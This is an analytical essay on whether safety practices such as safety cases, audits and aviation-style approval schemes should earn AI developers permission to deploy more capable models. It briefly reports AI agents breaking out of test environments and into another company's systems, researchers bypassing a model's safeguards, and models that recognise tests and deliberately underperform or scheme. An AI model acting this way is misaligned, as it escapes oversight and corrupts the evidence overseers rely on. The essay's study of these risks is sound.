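# Whether safety practices can earn AI developers the trust to deploy more capable systems

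## What it means to trust a developer and to permit deployment

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability currently available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards around them and publish much of what they find. They commonly argue that a developer that has handled its earlier systems carefully in these ways should have more freedom to release the next one, much as an aircraft maker with a good record gets a more favourable hearing than a newcomer.

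The developers' argument matters more as their systems grow more capable. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that solve complex problems without help, write their own internal code, and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Whether the argument is sound depends partly on what "trust" and "permission" mean, and people use both words loosely.

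### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of someone who could be let down by another party but believes it will do what they rely on it to do. That party is trustworthy if it is in fact competent and willing to do so. People can trust a party that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is, and a good deal of confusion about AI companies comes from mistaking a rise in trust for a rise in trustworthiness.

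The British philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *How to trust intelligently*, argued that sensible people want to trust only where trust is deserved, rather than simply to trust more. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gave the example of people who trusted too much when they placed their savings with Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran a vast fraud. On her account, trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. A company might therefore deserve trust to keep its customers' data private but not to judge whether its newest model could help someone build a weapon.

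A developer cannot produce well-placed trust directly. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* explains that the other party gives trust or withholds it. But a developer can be trustworthy and let others find that out. The lecture argues that audit bears on trust only because a good audit can reveal whether someone is trustworthy.

The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995 that people base trust on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task in hand. Benevolence is how far the other party's motives match those of the person who trusts, and integrity is how far it keeps to principles that this person finds acceptable. For a frontier developer, ability includes designing tests that would catch a dangerous skill in a model. Benevolence is tested when the developer has to weigh a risk to strangers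 against revenue, and integrity when a published policy becomes expensive to follow. The model of trust describes what people perceive, so they can credit a company with all three qualities when it has none of them.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) turns these grounds into a test of when trust is justified. It combines benevolence and integrity into one requirement, alignment of interests and values. The other requirement is competence. The AI system and the company that built it must each meet both requirements. Competence alone is not enough because a capable assistant can still serve interests other than the user's. In the paper's example, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's taste, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for preferential treatment. The user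 would struggle to notice this, because the developer knows what the system optimises for and which safety checks it went through, and the user does not.

Manzini and colleagues therefore ask for evidence at three levels: the design of the system, the practices of the organisation, and governance by outside bodies. They concede that commercial objectives put pressure on a company's internal safeguards, which may not be enough to justify trust without outside oversight. This concession is more interesting than it would be from a critic, because all of them worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. They focus on people who use an assistant, but the case for outside evidence looks even stronger for people who never chose the product and cannot protect themselves by giving it up.

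Justified trust is trust based on good evidence of trustworthiness. It can still be wrong, since good evidence sometimes misleads. Trust can also be unjustified but right by luck, as when someone trusts a developer because its chatbot has a pleasant manner, and the developer happens to be careful.

Manzini and colleagues point out that evidence also reduces the need for trust. A patient can rely on a hospital without knowing anyone there, because the staff are certified and must follow the law and professional rules. Some philosophers call this "confidence" and use "trust" only when we have to judge the other party's motives. Part of the dispute about AI developers is whether they should ask for trust at all, or whether inspection and law should provide confidence instead.

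### Two ways to be wrong

Since people may or may not trust a developer, and the developer may or may not deserve it, there are four possible situations.

| | The developer is trustworthy | The developer is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Others trust it** | Well-placed trust: useful systems reach people with tolerable risk | Misplaced trust: a dangerous system goes out, and people suffer the harm |
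| **Others do not trust it** | Misplaced distrust: a sound system stays back, and people lose its benefits | Well-placed distrust: a dangerous system stays back |

The table leaves out cases where a trustworthy developer releases a harmful system by honest mistake or a careless one releases a harmless system. Trustworthiness changes the odds of harm, and anyone deciding about a release must rely on those odds.

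Allowing a harmful release and blocking a beneficial one need not be equally bad. Suppose a new model has probability *p* of causing harm of size *H*, and otherwise brings a benefit of size *B*. Releasing it has a higher expected value than withholding it when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or equivalently when *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the possible harm is as large as the benefit, the chance of harm must be below 50 per cent. If the harm would be 99 times as large, the chance must be below 1 per cent. The same developer, with the same record, might therefore deserve permission to release a modest system but not a powerful one.

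Adding up benefits and harms ignores that the people who would bear the harm may not be the people who would enjoy the benefit. It also ignores that holding a model back for a month forgoes a month's benefit, whereas some releases are permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then copy and run, cannot recall them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the British House of Commons, lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It also cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity over the next decade, which gives a sense of what excessive caution could forfeit, though delaying any single release would forfeit far less.

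The events of June 2026 may illustrate the less discussed error. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

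Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the public lost a useful model for nearly three weeks with little benefit to safety. But this account comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and officials described the period differently. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, which does not appear to concede an error.

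Anthropic's remedy involved the same trade-off on a smaller scale. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. By Anthropic's own figures, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, whether the decision is about a request or a developer.

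### Who gives permission

Permission to deploy is whatever lets a release go ahead. It comes from the company's own decision, a regulator's approval or inaction, and acceptance by customers and the public.

The developer decides first whether to deploy a model, usually under rules it wrote itself. Many frontier developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. At release, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time, which is known as internal deployment. No customer has to agree to internal deployment, and often no regulator does either. Harm can also occur before release. The Business, Innovation,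 Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

As of December 2026, the United States did not require a licence before the release of a general-purpose model, one built for many tasks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. AP reports that an accord leading AI executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary.

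It is harder to say how voluntary the American scheme is in practice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory, because a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge for themselves how much pressure it involves.

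The Fable 5 controls came closer to a licence than anything in the June order. They required an approved export licence before any foreign person could use the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But the government imposed them after release, and they did not cover Americans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, arguing that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That may be a fair description of the administration's behaviour but not of the law, since the Act was still a bill in December.

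Individual states have concentrated on disclosure. From January 2027, frontier developers covered by New York's law must publish a transparency report before or at deployment, and large developers must also send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reporting duties do not require developers to wait for a response before deploying.

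Britain did not require a licence either, and had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation, and the Committee complains that this does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026) lists duties that include independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents, but no licence. The government had not yet produced a draft law.

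The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires documentation and risk assessment for general-purpose models but does not make developers wait for approval. China is the partial exception, because its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Companies have tended to treat the filing as a condition of launch.

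In most of these cases, the developer decides when to release a model, after tests that it has agreed to and with any disclosures the law requires. A government that objects intervenes after the release, if it has the power. Customers and the public provide a slower check because they can decline to use the model, and the Committee expects that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

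### From practice to permission

The claim that safety work earns permission to deploy contains four steps:

1. The practice lowers the risk.
2. People outside the company can tell that it does.
3. Their trust changes accordingly.
4. Permission widens.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. A developer may run every test its policy requires and still miss the capability that causes harm. Manzini and colleagues note that some behaviours stay unknown until people try novel inputs. A practice may also work without anyone outside the company being able to see that it does, perhaps because the company has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker.

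Trust does not always follow evidence. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which machines' human-like behaviour made up for low reliability in users' eyes, so trust can grow without any improvement in safety, and presumably a real improvement can fail to increase it. Permission depends on more than trust. On Anthropic's account, government testers thought highly even of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when the controls were imposed. Where no authority has the power to refuse a release, as in Britain, a developer can go ahead whether or not anyone trusts it.

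There are four views on whether safety practices justify letting a developer deploy more capable systems. The first is that rigorous engineering lowers risk in ways that others can check, and so earns the developer wider permission. For instance, a developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The second is that these practices may work, but only outside verification can justify trust, because a company's own word cannot establish that they do. The third is that methods that work on present systems cannot show that much more capable ones are safe, however honestly the developer applies them. The fourth is that safety procedures can win trust and permission while leaving the risk about the same.

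## The case that rigorous safety practice earns wider permission

Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability level. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limit or the safeguard requirement.

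The idea that better safety work should bring wider permission is older than the proposal. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other fields. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that company boards and regulators use one such practice, the safety case, in decisions about a system.

People already accept dangerous machines such as airliners and nuclear power stations. Engineers in those industries learned to make serious failures rare and to show regulators that they were rare. If AI developers can do both, blocking their systems would be misplaced distrust. Tying permission to evidence also gives companies a reason to pay for safety work. Otherwise a careful company pays for that work while a careless rival gets to market first. Altman and Brockman similarly argue that shared standards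 would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage.

Under this argument, the public need not believe in a developer's good intentions, and someone other than the developer makes the decision. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety regulation based on capability. The argument also requires that permission shrink when the evidence gets worse.

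### How twin-engine airliners won longer routes

Aviation offers a clear precedent. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops over the ocean, the crew must reach an airport on the remaining engine. For this reason, American rules long required these aircraft to stay within an hour's flying time of an airport unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised them to fly farther away.

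In 1985 the FAA began to let twin-engine airliners fly routes up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport, and Trans World Airlines flew the first such service, from Boston to Paris, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. FAA guidance in December 1988 made 180 minutes possible. The agency later explained in the Federal Register (2003) that an aircraft normally qualified for 120 minutes after its world fleet had run reliably for 250,000 engine-hours, and for 180 minutes after at least a year of reliable flying under the 120-minute permission. The industry calls these permissions ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

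The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made the policy binding. The technical requirements in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* cap the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over 12 months across the world fleet. The first two columns below give those limits, and the third is a simple calculation of how often an aircraft would lose both engines.

| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated double failures per billion flight hours |
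|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (300 in this calculation) | 0.01 | 1 |

Suppose each engine shuts down at a rate of *r* per hour. On a twin-engine aircraft, the first shutdown then happens at a rate of 2*r* per flight hour. The chance that the other engine stops during a diversion of *D* hours is about *rD*, so double failures happen at a rate of about 2*r*²*D*. Because *r* is squared, halving it would allow a diversion four times as long at the same risk. The FAA required a larger cut in the shutdown rate than this each time it extended the permitted diversion, so the calculated risk falls with each extension even though the aircraft flies farther from an airport.

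The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, which may not be true if, for example, a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The FAA therefore also examines maintenance, fuel supply and electrical power, and requires at least three independent sources of electricity.

A copy of the federal regulations at CustomsMobile lists engine shutdown rates that the world fleet must maintain after approval. The trade publication Defense Daily reported that twin-engine fleets had reached a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, when the limit for 180-minute flying was 0.02. On eight-hour flights, that meant one engine shutdown in roughly 6,200 flights.

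ETOPS worked as a bargain because everyone could count engine shutdowns the same way, and the fleet flew enough hours to make the rate meaningful. Altman and Brockman's proposal needs counterparts to both the permitted distance and the shutdown rate. To measure capability, OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with other tests. For the first threshold, it suggests criteria based on how well people can monitor what a model does.

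These measures are much less settled than engine-hours. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

### The Boeing 777's approval without a service record

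A new AI model has no service record, and its developer may replace it within months. The precedent of waiting for 250,000 engine-hours is therefore of limited use to a company that wants to release a new model, and the Boeing 777 is a closer match.

Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval as soon as the FAA certified the aircraft. The FAA had no procedure for this, since its method depended on experience in service. On 18 May 1994 it issued special conditions that allowed Boeing to substitute five kinds of evidence:

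1. Boeing had to design the aircraft for reliability.
2. It had to apply lessons from problems on earlier aircraft.
3. It had to carry out a set of tests, including 3,000 simulated flights of an engine with its surrounding equipment and 1,000 flight cycles of a complete aircraft.
4. It had to demonstrate reliability.
5. It had to track problems and resolve them.

The FAA judged that none of the five was sufficient alone but that together they were an acceptable substitute for airline experience. The 777 already had its 180-minute approval when it entered service with United Airlines in June 1995.

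The later rules made this a standard option. A manufacturer that chooses it must analyse its design with the aim of meeting the same shutdown rates that the service route requires, test any technology new to it, and fly diversions as long as the longest for which it wants approval. Failures in flight testing must also resemble, in type and frequency, those expected of aircraft that already have approval. A middle route requires 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the design and test evidence.

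The 777 shows that a regulator can give wide permission before a product has a record, which is what frontier developers want. But when the FAA reviewed the programme, it concluded in the Federal Register that most of the engine faults that appeared early in service could have been found during the 3,000-cycle tests. When engineers took the test engines apart, they noted several of the conditions that later caused engines to shut down or aircraft to divert. They classed these as minor deviations from normal, and nobody was required to investigate how they might develop.

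The FAA then required manufacturers to take the engine apart completely after the test and analyse anything abnormal, because experience had shown that its earlier requirements for the test were too weak. Experience had also made the 1,000-cycle requirement look less necessary, so in the same decision, on two new versions of the 777, the FAA replaced it with a demonstration that the aircraft could cope with ETOPS conditions.

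Boeing also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Engineers knew a great deal about how jet engines fail, so they could estimate an engine's likely shutdown rate from its design. No one can yet predict from a model's training plan which dangerous skills it will acquire.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case gives reasoning like the FAA's a standard form. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It spread as accidents led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case makes an argument about an outcome. Passing a list of tests is not enough, because the developer must also explain convincingly why the results mean that the system is safe enough. Until it does, everyone should assume that the system is unsafe.

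The developer begins with a claim, which needs a definition of "safe enough" and a setting in which it applies. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a claim for a model open to anyone with a free online account. In their example, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

Next, the developer argues for the main claim by breaking it into smaller claims that would together establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results or reports by outside experts. Finally, the developer looks for doubts and answers them. Assurance specialists call these doubts defeaters, meaning possible facts that would make the argument fail if true.

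Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. People writing a case look for what supports the claim and for defeaters that could undermine it, and they record the risk and uncertainty that remain. They should stop only when they can justify "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no realistic new information would overturn the conclusion.

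An independent reviewer then examines the case before it goes to the decision-makers. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could build on its existing policy, for instance by showing that a model stays below every capability threshold. But the developer would also have to justify the thresholds. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to explain what "sufficiently" means and why its safeguards meet that standard.

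Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe in them.

In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and his co-authors distinguished four types of argument. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause one, but measures such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if it had the ability and opportunity to do harm. (This concerns trust in the model, whereas the public's question is usually about trust in the company.) A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible, and is meant for when models are too capable for people to assess directly.

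Work on the trustworthiness type has begun. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a November 2026 agreement under which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. Two of the claims are that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

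### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model, M, to anyone with an account. It claims that for the next year M will not give serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer might define serious help as enabling people with basic training in biology to complete a step they could not complete with textbooks and a search engine. It supports the claim with an inability argument, which holds that M is not capable of giving such help and rests on four smaller claims.

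| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows which steps matter | A study of possible routes to a weapon, checked by outside biologists | An expert identifies a route or step that the study missed |
| M cannot give serious help with those steps | Laboratory troubleshooting questions, and a trial comparing novices who use M with novices who use only a search engine | Novices with M do better, or the trial is too small to show whether they do |
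| The tests brought out M's full ability | Testers removed M's refusals, gave it tools and trained it further in biology | Someone finds a better way to prompt M, or M recognised the tests and held back |
| The result will hold for a year | Forecasts of how much better prompts, tools and further training will make M | M improves faster than forecast, or a thief steals its weights and retrains it |

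The last row adapts an idea from Buhl and colleagues. In their sketch, the case includes a buffer for a year of better prompting and tools, along with some further training. Once the system has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case.

The trial in the second row can leave considerable uncertainty even if no participant succeeds. Suppose 30 novices use M while attempting a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous step, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The upper limit after no successes in *n* attempts is about 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 300 novices, all of them failing, to bring it down to 1 per cent.

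The third row may be the hardest to establish. A model that can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might perform worse on purpose. Testers can look for signs of this in its reasoning and retrain it to try harder, but finding none is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

The argument works only if all four claims are true. If the developer is 95 per cent confident in each, and its reasons for doubt are unrelated, it should be only about 81 per cent confident in all four. The remaining 19 per cent is not the chance of an attack, because M could be more helpful than the developer thinks without anyone misusing it.

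Suppose that outside testers retrain M for a few thousand dollars and it then guides novices through one of the steps. The developer can't save the inability argument by pointing to all the tests that M failed, so it must withdraw the claim or move to a control argument, perhaps that a classifier will block dangerous requests and that staff will catch people who try to get around it. That argument would need new evidence, such as the results of skilled testers trying to defeat the classifier. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to need this kind of argument as models became more dangerous, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to provide reliable assurance for such systems.

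### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to models still in training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

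The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical safeguards that the documentation should cover. First, developers should train the model in ways that do not reward cheating. Second, they should contain it in a secure test environment and attack that environment themselves to find gaps. Third, they should monitor what the model does, with alerts that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

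The guidelines also set out a decision process, according to 卜's Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not write the safety documentation writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review it, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and auditors should have enough access to check the documentation.

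The Indian Express points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before release. It had also paused training and held back a model. These are the company's own descriptions of its procedures, and they don't let outsiders judge how good the safety arguments are.

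The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of its existing practice. But he doubted that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### The organisation behind the document

A safety case depends on the people who run the tests and notice what goes wrong. Much research on this concerns high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five principles that these organisations share.

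The first is preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a small fault as a possible sign of something larger. An AI company that did this would investigate a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment much as it would a successful one. thezvi finds a gap in OpenAI's guidelines here. He wants a model's attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it.

Reluctance to simplify means not settling for the first convenient explanation. A team whose model scores well on a safety test would ask whether the model recognised the test. After an incident, the team would look for causes beyond "the model exploited a bug". In its guidelines, OpenAI asks researchers to rerun or alter parts of the training process to find out how a behaviour arose.

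Weick and Sutcliffe's third principle, sensitivity to operations, is close attention to what is happening now. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and pass possible problems to other automated systems to investigate. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computation required for the activity it covers.

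Commitment to resilience means assuming that some failures will get through and preparing to contain them and recover. A developer needs to be able to stop a run quickly and return to an earlier version of the model, and it needs several layers of protection. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other systems, as its only means of containment.

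The last principle is deference to expertise, under which a decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. An engineer on night duty who sees something alarming should be able to halt a valuable training run without waking an executive. OpenAI's August procedures come fairly close to this, since its safety, security and research teams should pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But the September vetoes belong to senior managers, and thezvi would extend them to the board and technical staff.

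David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and later left the company, thinks frontier developers should run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that OpenAI is not careful enough as it rushes from one launch to the next. His criticism supports the idea that AI developers can learn from older industries.

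Researchers derived the five principles largely by studying organisations that were already very safe. Such studies can't show that adopting the principles would make another organisation safer. That would require measuring the effects of safety programmes. Air traffic controllers also work with technology that changes slowly, so they have years to learn its normal behaviour, while an AI company may have only a few months with each model.

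### Two criticisms from safety specialists

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, want AI safety cases to succeed but are among their sharpest critics. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the method without much of its content. Buhl, Clymer and their co-authors recommended safety cases partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this comparison no longer supports the recommendation if AI researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

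Feakins and colleagues object most to the focus on deployment in AI safety cases. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards first and change the design to reduce them. Many AI safety cases are instead about whether a finished model does anything bad when people test it. The researchers point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the safety argument.

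The case of the 777 supports the objection, since tests were one of five elements and the FAA considered none of them enough alone. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the objection because they apply during training, though only to one stage of it. There may be a limit to how fully any developer can answer it. AI developers rely heavily on testing partly because they have few alternatives. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate the effect on its strength, whereas someone who changes a model's training data mostly has to train the model to find out what the change does.

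Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published framework, evidence sits directly beneath a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. Model M's case could go wrong in the same way. Novices failed a stand-in task, but if that task is harder than the real step, M might still help them with the real step. The developer would have to argue separately that the stand-in is no harder.

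They warn that a badly made case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. A British inquiry found that this had happened with the Nimrod, a military aircraft that exploded in 2006 despite having a completed safety case. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing safety cases harms people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues think a proper safety case would meet his concern, since its purpose is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

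The second criticism applies even to a case with no gaps in its argument. A good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) warned that this inference is becoming unreliable. Companies are under pressure to move quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny. They also increasingly use AI to write technical documents, and AI can produce a coherent argument that no person has thought through.

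Something similar happened with the 777 engines, long before AI could write reports. The teardown reports recorded the faults, but their readers did not understand what the faults meant. More complete reports would not have helped unless somebody had asked how a slightly abnormal part would behave after another thousand flights.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the people responsible for a decision show, in a way others can examine, that they understand the decision, why they have framed it as they have, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. A document called an Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough. It must show that the argument is consistent, rests on facts, and either agrees with outside sources or explains the difference.

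It must also list the simplifications that everyone knows are false but considers close enough to the truth for the decision. In M's case, one would be that the novices in the trial resemble real attackers. Writing this down encourages people to ask what would happen if an attacker were more patient or better funded.

The decision-maker then prepares a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about their own understanding of the matter. They should be able to explain, reason about, and challenge each of the four subjects, make predictions about it, and revise their view when the facts change. They also state what they do not understand and whether it matters. A director approving M would have to do more than sign the document. They might, for example, have to predict which parts of the case would fail if someone stole the model's weights.

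Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They played the roles themselves and found that the exercise improved both the safety argument and the system's design. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them, so it is not yet known whether the tests would expose an executive who had merely learned the right answers. The method would also take time, although it is meant partly to address a lack of time.

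The fictional company's safety case started from a real one that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Google DeepMind had made an inability argument that a model that is poor at acting unnoticed and at understanding its own situation could not do serious harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Stephen Barrett had already led an outside review of that case. Applying it to robots required further argument about how people would oversee the code. That raised questions about how quickly the company could respond to a problem, whether the AI's abilities would grow while the case was still in force, and what to do about code already running in customers' robots.

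A developer's case for a general-purpose model is therefore at most one component of the case that a particular use requires. Barrett and colleagues think customers would benefit from building on such components, but find that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

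## The case that only outside verification can justify trust

The developer produces most of a safety case. Its staff run the tests, decide which results matter and write the argument, and outsiders usually see only a summary. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Both pledges followed the Hugging Face incident, but they rest on an older argument that a developer's own account of its safety cannot justify trust, even when the account is true.

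### Why a developer's own report proves little

A developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do, and it gains customers and investment by appearing safe. Outsiders therefore have to consider whether a careless developer would make the same safety claims.

Suppose half of a group of developers are careful and half are careless. Each publishes a report on its own model, and 95 per cent of the careful ones conclude that the model is safe. So do 90 per cent of the careless ones, because they tested less or left out the bad results. A favourable report should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. The careful developers may have done excellent work, but readers can't tell their reports from the others. Suppose instead that an outside examiner would pass 95 per cent of the careful developers and 20 per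 cent of the careless ones. A pass would raise the estimate from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent.

A company's word still has some value. A company concerned only with appearances would tend to avoid disclosing an embarrassing failure or holding back a profitable model, so a developer that does either gives some evidence of good faith. The argument is much stronger against the safety claims that accompany a launch, because every developer wants to make them. It also doesn't depend on anyone lying, since people who have worked on a model for a year may share an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

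### From ethics principles to audits

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) sets out an early version of the argument. By then, more than 80 organisations had adopted principles for ethical AI, but these often lacked guidance on how to put them into practice. Avin and his co-authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that developers must follow good practice and "be seen to follow" it.

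They proposed seven mechanisms. Some, such as keeping development records for later inspection, would improve the developer's own work. Others, such as rewards for finding flaws and a trusted body that takes anonymous incident reports from companies, would give outsiders a reason to look for problems. Third-party auditing deals with evidence that a company cannot publish, such as users' private data. The auditor sees it in confidence and tells the public whether the company's claims are true.

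The proposal by Avin and colleagues depends on people trusting the auditor and on companies facing consequences if they fail an audit. It mostly leaves out developers' motives. An audit can show that a company ran the tests it said it ran, but much less about what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

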